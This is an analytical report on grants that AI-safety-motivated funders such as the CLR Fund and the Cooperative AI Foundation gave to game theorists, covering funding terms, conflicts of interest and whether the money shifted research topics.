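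Treutlein's first grant, of 129,784 Canadian dollars, covered his tuition and a scholarship of 75,310 Canadian dollars for living costs. The managers expected him to spend some of the scholarship on saving time, for example by renting a flat near the university. The fund later added money to cover a delay caused by the pandemic and a further seven months of study. Treutlein later won fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. He thanks all three funders in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a game-theoretic report on how agents that cannot communicate might still cooperate if their decisions are correlated.

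Ahmed's year at Cambridge was for research on a related idea, evidential decision theory. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma without any contact. A causal decision theorist says that neither copy can affect the other, so both should defect. An evidential decision theorist says that one copy's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, so both should cooperate. Ahmed planned to write a book, and the managers wanted to draw philosophers' attention to the weaknesses of causal reasoning. They doubted the work would ever apply to AI safety, but they also wanted experience in making grants to academics.

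Oesterheld, Conitzer's co-author, received his grant in the fourth year of his doctorate. The managers thought the extra time would be especially valuable because he was likely to move to Conitzer's new lab at Carnegie Mellon, which specialised in the research they cared about.

Sauerberg's buy-out was for research on safe Pareto improvements, which aim to limit the harm when bargaining fails. Suppose two countries let AI negotiators settle a dispute, and failed talks would lead to a costly fight. Before the talks begin, both countries could tell their negotiators to bargain as they otherwise would, but to replace any fight with a weighted coin toss that gives each side the same chance of winning as the fight would. Both countries would be better off if the talks failed, and neither would be worse off if they succeeded. This works only if each country trusts the other's instructions. Sauerberg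 was to study how cryptographic commitments, which let someone seal a decision now and prove later what it was, could make such arrangements possible.

### What the overhead cap is worth

Grants to individuals largely avoid overhead. Treutlein's first grant went through the University of Toronto, but all of it covered tuition and his scholarship. By contrast, overhead at the fund's 10% ceiling would have left Michigan about $228,000 of its $251,060 grant for research.

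Without the cap, Michigan might have kept much more. The table assumes a rate of 60%, between Carnegie Mellon's federal and private rates, though Michigan's own rate may differ. The middle row exempts tuition and assumes that the grant covered two years of it for one student at the price the fund paid for DiGiovanni, about $101,000 in total.

| Overhead rule | Left for research | Kept by the university |
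|---|---|---|
| 10% of all direct costs | $228,000 | $23,000 |
| 60% of direct costs other than tuition | $195,000 | $56,000 |
| 60% of all direct costs | $157,000 | $94,000 |

The cap is therefore worth between $33,000 and $71,000 on a grant of this size, or roughly one to two semesters of a student's tuition and stipend. But this is the fund's current rule, and the managers did not mention overhead when they explained the Michigan grant in 2021, so the university may have agreed to a different share.

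### Shared values and old colleagues

Unlike NSF reviewers, the CLR Fund's managers judged applicants' values as well as their projects. They described Oesterheld as committed to the Center's mission and were reassured by Stiennon's ties to the AI safety community. They admired Treutlein for leaving a successful music career for a riskier one in mathematics and machine learning, mainly to do good. They wrote nothing about Ahmed's values and relied on his academic record instead.

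There is a reason to treat the two kinds of grant differently. The value of a scholarship depends mostly on what the student chooses to do afterwards, so the student's motives matter, whereas Ahmed proposed a defined piece of research that would be equally valuable whatever he believed. But applicants who know that motives matter have a reason to exaggerate their agreement with the funder. At least one did not need to, since the managers funded Treutlein even though they wrote that he did not intend to make s-risks the main focus of his career.

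Treutlein had also worked for the Center. So had Tobias Pulver, who received $65,397 towards a master's degree in Zurich, and Kaj Sotala, who received $50,083 for independent research. Two of the three managers had worked with Treutlein, and two had worked with Pulver. The managers disclosed this and said they had considered the conflict of interest carefully. In both cases the third manager was also in favour, but this was a weak safeguard because two votes were enough to approve a grant. NSF would normally exclude a reviewer who had recently worked with the applicant.

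The managers defended grants to people they knew by arguing that these were especially cost-effective, presumably because they already had the information that reviewers would otherwise have to gather. They added that they were spending time getting to know other candidates. The argument is reasonable for a fund with three managers and small grants, but it favours people already in the network and is not evidence of whether a stranger would have used the money better.

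The fund does not make grants to the Center or its affiliated projects. But in 2024 it paid $3,000 to Dylan Xu and £3,200 to Niels Warncke for joint projects with the Center's staff. Both later joined the Center as fellows. Cooper helped decide on Oesterheld's grant in 2021 and later joined the lab that Oesterheld was expected to move to. Her move shows how small this field is, but it does not cast doubt on the earlier decision.

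### Smaller grants since 2022

The fund made 20 of its 46 grants before 2022, averaging about $58,000 each. The 26 since then have averaged about $18,000, and none has gone to an organisation or a professor's research group. The largest of these, $85,144, paid for Timothy Chan's master's degree in computer science. The fund has made only three grants since the start of 2025, totalling about $8,000.

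The managers have also stopped publishing their reasons for making grants. On an older version of its page, the Center on Long-Term Risk promised explanations for the 2022 grants, but the current list gives only a line on each project. The older page also listed eight grants in 2023, worth $132,500, while the current one lists five, so the list may be incomplete or the Center may have changed how it counts.

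The fund has not explained the decline. Donations may have fallen, or the managers may think the Cooperative AI Foundation serves professors better, since it began taking applications after the Michigan grant and usually gives more than the CLR Fund can afford. The fund still makes some small grants for research related to game theory. In 2024 it gave Julia Karbing £10,355 towards a doctorate on machine learning and multi-agent safety, and Sung En Chiang £2,000 to study cheating in safe Pareto improvements.

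## Whether the money changed which problems were studied

The grants seem to have only slightly changed what established game theorists studied. Vincent Conitzer, Michael Wellman and Ariel Procaccia had each published work close to their funded projects before receiving money from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) or the Center on Long-Term Risk. The grants may have influenced students more, because students have no earlier subject to give up, but there is less evidence about them.

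### Selection, inducement and entry

Money can move a field in three ways. In selection, a funder finds researchers who are already moving toward the topics it favors. In inducement, researchers switch topics because of the money. In entry, the money pays for newcomers, mostly doctoral students, who would otherwise have studied something else or left research. Each should leave a different pattern in the dated publications.

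| Channel | Papers before the grant | Papers after the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already on the funded topic | More of the same, perhaps sooner |
| Inducement | On other topics | A jump to the funded topic, and perhaps a return to the old ones when the money ends |
| Entry | None, because the authors are new | First papers on the funded topic by new authors |

Suppose a professor publishes four papers a year on auctions and one on bargaining, and then wins a grant for bargaining. If she still publishes one bargaining paper a year, the grant probably paid for work she would have done anyway. If she now publishes three on bargaining and two on auctions, it changed her mix of topics. If she keeps publishing four auction papers a year while a new student writes two extra papers on bargaining, the change came from a new researcher joining the field.

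Real records are harder to interpret, partly because professors often have a first result before they apply. One early paper therefore doesn't prove that they would have continued without the grant. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also gave game theorists a reason to write about AI agents, whoever funded them. A rise in such papers since 2021 is weak evidence that the grants had an effect, unless unfunded researchers wrote fewer of them.

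### The Future of Life Institute's grants of 2015

Six years before CAIF existed, Conitzer and Wellman both had money from a funder worried about advanced AI, the Future of Life Institute. The first round of its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gave 37 researchers $6.5 million, which came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports nearly 300 applicants, so about 12% succeeded. She also quotes one winner, Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who works on preferences and voting. Rossi welcomed the programme because its emphasis on safety and on combining disciplines filled a gap in international funding.

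Conitzer, then at Duke, received $200,000 to build moral judgment into AI systems (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*). His team, which included philosophers and psychologists, pointed out that most AI systems judge an action only by its consequences, whereas people also care about rights, promises, motives and past favours. As part of the project, the team trained software to predict how morally wrong people would rate an action on a scale from 1 to 5. After a year, the best version was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

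Another part was game theory, which the team planned to test on variants of the trust game. In a typical version, one player has $10 and can send any of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. If the first player sends everything and gets half of the $30 back, both end up with $15. But a selfish second player would keep it all, so under the standard analysis the first player should send nothing. In practice, first players often send money and second players often return some of it. Conitzer's team defined a rule for what an ethical player would do, justified it from basic principles, and wrote an algorithm to compute it.

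This part followed an existing interest, since Conitzer had published an "ethical" solution for a class of two-player games with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain in 2008. The surveys and the machine learning look newer, and that work continued. Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* describes a Duke student team that took its name from the grant and made a game about who should receive a donated kidney. A team on moral AI followed the next year. In 2024 Conitzer published a book on the subject with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. Of all the small grants to game theorists, this one seems the most likely to have opened a new line of work for an established professor, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer might have started working together at Duke without it.

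Wellman also received $200,000 to study how trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) describes his group's work on spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing a bid they intend to cancel. The group reproduced spoofing in simulated markets so that regulators might learn to recognise it. Wellman hoped that lessons from regulating trading programs would carry over to much more advanced AI.

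He was interested in the subject before he received the grant. In 2013 he and his student Elaine Wah modelled traders who profit from being milliseconds faster than everyone else. On 4 June 2015, four weeks before the Institute announced its winners, he gave a talk at Michigan under the title of his funded project, though he must have had the application in mind by then.

The Institute also funded work much closer to today's cooperative AI. Benja Fallenstein's project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was mainly about aligning very capable systems with human interests, but it included "obstacles to flexible cooperation in multi-agent settings". So in 2015 the programme funded the question that now defines Conitzer's lab, but at a nonprofit, while the university game theorists proposed projects on ethics and finance.

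Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after eighteen months. Its staff judged that nine promising projects would probably not have happened without it, and that eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. The staff did not name the projects, so it is unclear where they placed Conitzer's and Wellman's. They had also become more worried about applicants who describe their existing research as safety research and then carry on with it. In a grant database, this relabelling looks like a change of topic caused by the money, while in a publication list it looks as if the funder chose people already doing the work.

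The grants were too small to give the researchers much reason to change which problems they studied. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, which the reviewers noted was less than the cost of one doctoral student. Conitzer's and Wellman's grants came to about $67,000 a year each if they ran for the full three years.

The programme may also have influenced research through NSF calls for proposals. After the Institute published an open letter on AI research priorities, an NSF official contacted Stuart Russell, who argued for including similar language in a call. Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over such calls than the staff had thought. A sentence in an NSF call can reach far more game theorists than a $200,000 grant, but its effect is almost impossible to trace to a donor.

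### Papers before and after

The table lists some of the papers that Conitzer, Wellman and Procaccia published before and after a mission-driven grant. Because it is a selection, it can show that an interest came before the money but not how much the balance of their work shifted.

| Researcher and grant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, founding money for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), 2021 | Commitment (2006); beliefs of an agent that cannot tell when it is (2015); mutual disarmament (2017); designing the preferences and identities of AI agents (2019) | Players that can simulate each other (2023); agents that forget (2023); cooperation between similar language models (2026) |
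| Wellman, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021 | High-speed trading (2013); spoofing (2017); training strategies with deep learning (2019) | Better models of complicated games (2023); comparing negotiation strategies (2024); bargaining with private information (2025) |
| Procaccia, CAIF, 2024 | Fairness of Nash welfare (2016); voting on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars (2018); learning values from several teachers (2021) | Combining several people's reward functions into one policy (2024) |

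Conitzer's record is the clearest evidence that funders selected researchers who were already working on these problems. His 2015 paper concerned a person who wakes up and can't tell whether she has already been awake. Philosophers treat this as a puzzle, but it is an ordinary situation for a program that someone has copied or reset. His 2017 work with Yuan Deng looked at players who take turns permanently giving up some of their options, as two countries might each scrap one class of missile at a time.

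The 2019 paper comes closest to the lab's subject. Economists and AI researchers usually assume that each agent has a fixed identity, preferences and beliefs. Conitzer argued that designers of AI systems must choose all three. For example, a company with a thousand self-driving cars must decide whether each car is a separate agent or the whole fleet is one, and how much each car should care about other people's passengers. As a Carnegie Mellon University professor, he listed "Designing preferences, beliefs, and identities for artificial intelligence" as FOCAL's first research direction, which is nearly the title of the 2019 paper. He also argued that researchers often overlook the chance to design agents "fundamentally unlike strategic human agents" because they take themselves as the model.

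The funders did not give Conitzer his research question, but they may have changed how much time he spent on it. At Duke he also worked on voting, auctions, kidney exchange and security, and NSF had funded his work on social choice and mechanism design since 2015. After 2021, more of his papers were on cooperation among AI agents, many of them written with students in the new lab. But he has kept his other interests. In 2024 he, Russell and others published a paper arguing that social choice should guide how AI systems learn from people who disagree.

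Some of the change came from a student, Caspar Oesterheld, who had already worked on how programs might cooperate by reading each other's code. He joined Conitzer's group at Duke about three years before the large grant for FOCAL and brought the topic to Conitzer. In May 2021, the month in which Macroscopic Ventures first committed money to CAIF, the two published their paper on safe Pareto improvements, which are arrangements that reduce the harm when bargaining fails.

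Wellman's case looks more like a series of small inducements. His method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, has stayed the same for about twenty years, and NSF has paid for much of it, but he has applied it to different problems. He used the Institute's money to study financial markets and the Center's to study bargaining, and he is now using CAIF's to measure how cooperative AI agents are. Bargaining is the largest step of the three, because his earlier applications were mostly auctions and trading.

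But outside collaborators and other funders were also drawing Wellman's group towards bargaining, as its negotiation papers of 2023 and 2024 show. Bargaining was becoming a standard test for learning agents, so Wellman might have taken it up without the Center's grant, perhaps a year or two later.

### Combining several people's wishes into one policy

The subject of Procaccia's grant differed in detail from his earlier work but shared most of its mathematics. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave him $233,264 for a project called "Policy Aggregation". A policy is a rule that specifies what an AI system should do in every situation, and a reward function scores each action in each situation. Social choice theorists usually study how a group should pick one candidate from a list, while Procaccia studied how a group whose members have different reward functions should pick one policy.

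Suppose a robot works twelve hours a day for three flatmates and can spend each hour in the kitchen or in the garden. Here a policy is just the number of kitchen hours, *x*. The robot infers the flatmates' reward functions by inverse reinforcement learning, only from watching them do chores. It concludes that Ana gets 3 points for every hour it works in the kitchen, that Ben gets 2, and that Chloe gets 10 for every hour in the garden.

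If the robot adds up the points, an hour in the garden is worth 10 and an hour in the kitchen 5, so it spends all day in the garden. But Chloe would behave exactly the same way if her garden hours were worth 1 point each, and then the robot would spend all day in the kitchen. The sum depends on a number the robot can't observe.

Voting avoids this by using only rankings. Ana and Ben both prefer more kitchen hours to fewer, so they outvote Chloe two to one. The robot spends all twelve hours in the kitchen and Chloe gets nothing.

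Nash welfare multiplies the totals, which are 3*x* for Ana, 2*x* for Ben and 10(12 − *x*) for Chloe. The product, 60*x*²(12 − *x*), is largest at eight kitchen hours, where it equals 24 × 16 × 40 = 15,360. Seven hours give 14,700 and nine give 14,580. Changing the scale of Chloe's points doesn't affect this choice. The two people who want the kitchen get two thirds of the robot's time and Chloe gets a third, which is more proportionate than the vote's result.

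Nash welfare also has a weakness. Chloe would behave the same way if a garden hour gave her 20 points and a kitchen hour 10, because the garden would still be 10 points better. But her total would then be 240 − 10*x*, and the product 6*x*²(240 − 10*x*) would keep rising until *x* reached 12, so the robot would spend the whole day in the kitchen. The result depends on another number that nobody can observe. To use Nash welfare, the flatmates need to agree on a zero point, such as the worst day the robot could give each of them.

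Rankings don't require people to agree on a zero point, but ordinary voting rules are designed for a short list of candidates, and a robot with many rooms and tasks has infinitely many policies. Procaccia, Parand Alamdari and Soroush Ebadian addressed this problem in a paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. All the achievable combinations form a solid shape with flat sides, and each person's total reward increases steadily in one direction across it. A person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies they like less.

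In the flat, the shape is the line from 0 to 12 kitchen hours. Ana and Ben like eight hours better than two thirds of the line, and Chloe likes it better than one third. Changing anyone's units or zero point does not change these fractions. The robot can now use familiar voting rules. The Borda count, which adds up ranks, gives eight hours a score of 5/3 and twelve hours a score of 2, so the kitchen again gets all twelve hours. A rule that makes the unhappiest person's rank as high as possible picks six hours, which everyone likes better than half of the alternatives.

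A result in geometry limits how badly such a rule can do. For any shape and any number of people, each person who has a preference ranks the policy at the shape's centre of mass above at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of all policies. Exact volumes become very hard to calculate when there are many situations and actions, so a real system would have to estimate them by sampling. CAIF's description of the project includes testing whether the methods are practical to compute and what people think of the resulting behaviour.

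This project built on Procaccia's earlier work. In 2016 he and five colleagues showed that maximising Nash welfare is a remarkably fair way to divide things that can't be split. In 2018 he helped build a system that learned from 1.3 million people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars and then, in effect, held an election among those people for each new dilemma. In 2021 he and two co-authors studied how to learn what several teachers value by watching them, assuming that the teachers broadly agree. The project was new in letting people disagree, letting each decision affect the next, and voting over volumes of policies instead of a list of candidates.

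The dates also suggest that the foundation chose a researcher already inclined toward this work. Papers for that conference were due in May 2024, early in a grant that ran from 2024 to 2025, so the central idea must have existed within a few months of the grant's start and perhaps before it. Procaccia had also spent a decade combining social choice with AI, partly with NSF money. The foundation may still have decided which of his ideas he pursued first.

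### The price of a new topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has measured how much it costs to change what scientists study, using the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also issues calls on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for each. Some of its reasons for issuing these calls resemble CAIF's neglectedness test. In the appendix to his study, Myers quotes an NIH institute director who used them to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

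In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) tested whether winning a grant changes what scientists study by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but not all funded. NIH assigns proposals to review panels by their science and to funding institutes by the disease they concern. A panel of experts on bacteria might therefore give two proposals the same score when only one is going to an institute with money left. The difference in what the two scientists later publish is a fair estimate of the grant's effect. Myers reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

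He estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics by looking at which funding calls they entered. For each scientist and call, he had the money on offer, whether the scientist applied, and how closely the call resembled the scientist's past papers. If scientists pass over a large sum for a distant topic and compete for a smaller one close to their own work, he can infer how much they dislike changing topics. His model also accounts for competition, because a call that attracts many applicants gives each a smaller chance of winning.

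The similarity measure gives more weight to rare terms. Other things being equal, a shared term that occurs in one paper out of a thousand adds 250 times as much to two documents' score as a shared term that occurs in one paper out of four. By this measure, similarity to past work influenced the decision to apply far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect on a scientist whose work was among the closest 1% to a call was roughly 100 times the effect at the 80th percentile.

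Myers estimated that scientists would want about $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces an earlier summary, in which a shift of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply initial funding of about $330,000 a year.

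One of his illustrations is an economist who has just studied whether large drug companies are better at discovering drugs. A close follow-up would be another paper on the advantages of size, while a project at the average distance would be about experience and alliances in drug development. An outsider would see both as papers about how drug companies do research, but the economist would be indifferent between them only if the average project came with four times the money.

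Yet targeted calls may still be good value. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the scientists who answered them tended to be more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost. The Research on Research Institute in London compared what Swiss and Norwegian scientists published before, during and after targeted grants, and it also found that the grants did not shift their topics in the longer term (Science Business, *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*).

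Two of the grants to game theorists are small by this standard. Procaccia's $233,264 and the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant for Wellman are each about 6% of $4 million. If changing a researcher's direction takes as much money in both fields, neither grant could have paid for more than a tiny change, and both men would have accepted because their work was already close to what the funders wanted. Conitzer's $3.5 million is much closer to $4 million. It was also worth more than the same sum in an NIH competition, because he didn't have to compete for it.

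Getting theorists to change topics probably costs less than getting medical researchers to do so. Part of the cost in medical research is equipment, and a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. A theorist who moves from auctions to bargaining mostly has to read and think, though that takes time, and reviewers in the new area don't yet know their name. A theory group can also add a topic without dropping its old one. A grant of about $230,000 might pay one doctoral student for two years to write about bargaining while the rest of the group continues to study auctions. The funder then gets new papers on its topic, but the professor's own research hardly changes.

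Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change direction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's teaching buy-outs come close, because they give researchers time without requiring results in advance. A founding grant like FOCAL's also comes close, because the lab could hire people before it had settled on its problems.

### What the funders can fairly claim

The best argument that the money mattered rests on Conitzer's lab. By 2021 he was interested in how AI agents could cooperate and had one student who cared deeply about the question. Five years later he had a lab with its own name, several doctoral students and postdocs, a published agenda and a steady run of papers on the subject. A professor with the same interests and only NSF grants would have had to present each project as work on auctions, voting or algorithms, and his students would have written about those.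 The field's name also matters, because a doctoral student can now apply for a fellowship in cooperative AI, which did not exist as a field before 2020.

Sceptics can answer that funders chose these people for what they had already done. The managers of the Center on Long-Term Risk backed Wellman partly because he already took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and CAIF's founding grant went to someone whose 2019 paper could have served as the proposal. Conitzer's views also changed for reasons that had little to do with money. In 2016 he told an interviewer that AI wiping out humanity would not be a real threat for a long time, and that human-like AI might be decades away. Language models improved enormously between then and the founding of FOCAL, and that progress could have changed his mind without a grant.

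For senior researchers, the sceptics have the stronger argument. The funders found people whose interests were close to their own and paid them to do more of the same work, probably sooner and with more help. That is still useful. If Wellman's group started work on bargaining two years earlier than it otherwise would have, that may matter to a funder who expects advanced AI soon.

The money may have had more effect on students, but the best-documented cases are weak evidence that it drew new people into the field. Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein both had ties to the Center's circle before it gave them scholarships. The Center on Long-Term Risk had also accepted Anthony DiGiovanni for a summer research fellowship before its fund paid for his release from teaching. He was already a doctoral student in statistics and would have remained one without the grant, which gave him more time for research.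 His supervisor agreed that the teaching job would have been worse for his career.

Myers's comparison of lucky and unlucky applicants would separate selection from the other two channels, but CAIF made only three research grants in its 2024 competition, too few for a statistical test. A smaller study could still use CAIF's reviewer scores to find the rejected proposals that came closest to funding, and check whether those applicants published on their proposed topics anyway. If they did, the grants to similar people mostly selected researchers who would have done the work without them.

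The doctoral fellowships offer better data. In the first competition, CAIF paid eight students in full, gave eight others a place without the money, and turned the rest away. Anyone can follow the publication records of all three groups. If the paid fellows are still writing about cooperation among AI systems in 2030 and most of the rejected applicants have moved to other subjects, the money probably kept people in the field. The comparison would be imperfect because CAIF presumably gave the money to the students it thought strongest or neediest. A lottery among applicants of similar quality would remove that problem at almost no cost to the foundation.

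## How academics dealt with funders who had a mission

Game theorists who took money from mission-driven funders mostly kept writing about equilibria, payoffs and preferences, rather than the catastrophes their funders wrote about. The public terms of the grants did not prevent this. The funders' links to AI companies deserve more scrutiny. Those links are well documented, but nobody has shown that they changed a research result.

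### What a researcher agrees to

Schmidt Sciences gives a professor a simple letter with a gift but requires a contract for a grant, which sets which law applies, who owns inventions and who pays if someone sues, according to its *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026). In the 2026 joint call, Schmidt Sciences expects a yearly report on progress and spending and normally lets the awardee own inventions. It also bars lobbying, so a theorist could use the money to prove that a certain pricing algorithm keeps prices high but not to campaign for a ban on it.

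The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) guidelines for applicants list the costs it will cover, including publishing. They do not specify whether CAIF can read a paper before publication, how often researchers must report, or how they should acknowledge the funding. The individual agreements presumably settle these points, but they are not public.

A veto over publication is unlikely. American research universities generally refuse contracts that give a sponsor one, partly because research that can be published freely is exempt from most export controls. A veto would also conflict with the Cooperative AI Foundation's charitable purposes, which, according to its 2024 accounts, include spreading the useful results of the research it supports.

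Google.org has the strictest published terms in the 2026 call. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*, researchers must release their code under an open licence within three months of writing it, file no patents, and make their data freely available where privacy law allows. If a doctoral student spent a year building a virtual marketplace for AI agents and another year running experiments in it, competitors could download each part three months after she wrote it and might publish first. This risk is much smaller for theorists. Projects must also comply with Google's AI Principles, which Google writes and can change, as it did in February 2025. Applicants can decline these conditions on the form and still compete for the other partners' money.

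Applicants to CAIF's own programme take a small risk, because a proposal often contains its author's best unpublished idea. CAIF's trustees may read applications if necessary, and two of the five current trustees work at Google DeepMind. NSF applicants run a similar risk, since their reviewers are often direct rivals.

### Tracing a paper to its funder

NSF requires researchers to cite the award number in their papers, so anyone can trace a paper to a grant. Private money is harder to trace, even when researchers disclose it properly. Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 agenda lists Polaris Ventures as a funder, and the 2026 paper on cooperation between similar language models lists Macroscopic Ventures, which is the same donor under its current name. Someone who searches only for that name will miss the earlier paper.

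The 2023 paper from Michael Wellman's group thanks the Effective Altruism Foundation, which handled the CLR Fund's payments at the time. Readers can infer from the name that the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, but not that the fund exists to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). A permanent grant number would be an easy way to let readers identify the fund and its purpose.

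The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was open about its donor from the beginning. Its early website carried a statement from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, as Macroscopic was then called, about the center's $15 million commitment. CAIF also noted there that the *Nature* commentary of 4 May 2021 had announced the new foundation, so the article that made the scientific case for the field also told readers who would fund it.

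### One project, two descriptions

The table compares how funders and researchers have described the same work.

| Project | The funder's description | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer's lab | Learning how to avoid catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems | Game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation |
| Wellman's CLR Fund grant | Designing and evaluating bargaining agents, paid for by a fund for reducing s-risks | More accurate payoffs from the same number of simulations |
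| Procaccia's CAIF grant | Aligning an AI system with a group of people | Choosing one policy for people with different reward functions |

The two descriptions of Procaccia's project are almost the same, because "alignment" is now an ordinary word in machine learning. The descriptions of Wellman's project differ most. To get from s-risks to the 2023 paper, one has to accept that failed bargaining between powerful AI systems could cause enormous suffering, that better-designed agents would fail less often, that designers need to analyse games too complicated to write down, and that better payoff estimates would help them do so. If each step had a 70% chance of being right, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. The fund's managers had to judge all four steps, while the paper's reviewers only had to judge whether the estimates were better, which they could check.

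This division suits both sides. Wellman did not have to defend a view about astronomical suffering at a computer science conference, and the fund got work that specialists had reviewed. But the reviewers' approval is not evidence for the first three steps.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) mostly uses the researchers' vocabulary in its project summaries. Of the twelve projects it had listed by December 2024, only the description of Conitzer's mentions catastrophe, and none mentions s-risks. Joseph Halpern's project at Cornell is about defining intention, including the shared intention of a group, and about how agents could signal what they intend to do. For example, if a delivery robot signals that it will wait for another at a narrow door but then goes first, the other robot should trust its signals less. Halpern planned to study how agents could reward or punish each other according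 to how reliable they are. The project gave a new use to a formal definition of intention that he had published with Max Kleiman-Weiner in 2018, in a paper about blame and moral responsibility.

CAIF's staff have also tried to distance the foundation from s-risk. Someone who worked for both CAIF and the Center on Long-Term Risk publicly asked for an overview of AI safety organisations to make clear that CAIF does not focus on s-risk and has no formal affiliation with the Center, though the two share some personnel. This person said that CAIF's founders and leaders are motivated by a variety of catastrophic risks from AI. The overview was then changed.

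The same person objected to summarizing CAIF's scope as "foundational game theory research" and expected most of its money and staff time to go to machine learning. That has not clearly happened with the grants. About a quarter of the money in the December 2024 list went to researchers whose main field is machine learning, or about two fifths if the two game theory projects that train or score learning agents are included. Staff time may have followed a different pattern.

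### What the recipients have said

Vincent Conitzer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has said the most, and he sounds more worried now than in 2016, when he thought the danger to humanity was far off. The Future of Life Institute later asked him why he cares about "AI Existential Safety". His answer is undated but mentions his lab, so it comes from 2021 or later. He expects AI systems to control more of the world and to deal with each other "with little or no potential for human mediation". He fears that if each one stubbornly pursues its own goals, the outcome could be far worse for everyone than if they had cooperated.

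One of his examples is the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. It pays both owners the lower claim, then adds $2 for whoever made it and takes $2 from the other. If both claim $100, both get $100. But an owner who claims $99 instead gets $101, while the other gets $97 and would have done better to claim $98. The undercutting ends only when both claim $2. People who play the game often claim much more than that, which is one reason to think standard game theory is a poor guide to how agents should behave.

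Conitzer answered a question about survival as a game theorist, without mentioning extinction. He returned to his idea of designing agents unlike human players, and admitted that this would make many of the intuitions researchers have about games and beliefs less reliable. His answer shows that he shares part of his funders' concern and thinks it raises good research questions, which would be reason enough to take the money.

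In his 2016 remarks about trading programs, Wellman touched on far more capable AI. Halpern and Ariel Procaccia do not seem to have said publicly what they think of their funders' fears. Few recipients of these grants have discussed their funders beyond thanking them, but that means little, since perhaps nobody asked them, and professors rarely comment on NSF's aims either.

### The funders' ties to AI companies

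Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's main donor, invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Jaan Tallinn, who also supports Conitzer's lab, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The other investors included Macroscopic, under its original name; Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures; and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy runs the 2026 call. Anthropic also named Macroscopic and Tallinn among the investors in its second round, in 2022, which was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Macroscopic's EA Forum profile lists both investments, but the size of its stake is not public.

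In 2024 three of the five trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) worked for companies that develop AI: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Amodei was a trustee until 1 March 2025. On CAIF's current list of trustees, only Dafoe and Thore Graepel have company jobs, both at Google DeepMind. Three of CAIF's seven advisers, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have led projects that it funded. Jaques also works part-time at Google DeepMind.

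The accounts also list an "R Donnelly", who resigned as a trustee on 6 June 2025. This is very likely Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded Macroscopic, although the accounts give only his first initial and do not mention Macroscopic beside his name. Jesse Clifton, who also works for Macroscopic, joined the board on the same day, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Cooperative AI Foundation*. This suggests that the donor was replacing one representative with another.

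CAIF reported no related-party transactions for 2024, although nearly all its income that year came from Macroscopic. This may be correct, because UK accounting rules do not generally treat two charities as related just because they share a trustee.

Google DeepMind helped to launch the 2026 call and also influenced its content. Schmidt Sciences names three papers that inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, the British funder ARIA and CAIF. Google DeepMind's paper is about the risk that very capable AI will emerge from a network of less capable agents instead of a single model. A company that builds such agents therefore helped to decide which questions about their safety outsiders would be paid to study. It also knows more than most academics about how the agents work, and the questions might have been worse without its influence.

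### A conflict of interest is not proof of influence

A person has a conflict of interest when their position gives them a reason to prefer one outcome. They exert influence only if something changes as a result, such as a decision, a question or a finding. The record on these funders contains several actual or potential conflicts, but almost no evidence of influence on results.

In 2024 CAIF paid the University of Michigan under a grant for Wellman and Chakraborty to measure how cooperatively AI agents behave, including agents built on language models. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells such models. CAIF's rules required its trustees to decide on grants of that size, so Amodei had a potential conflict of interest whether or not he took part in the decision. Nobody has alleged that he influenced it, and the project does not obviously favour Anthropic, since its measures could make the company's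 models look worse than its competitors' models.

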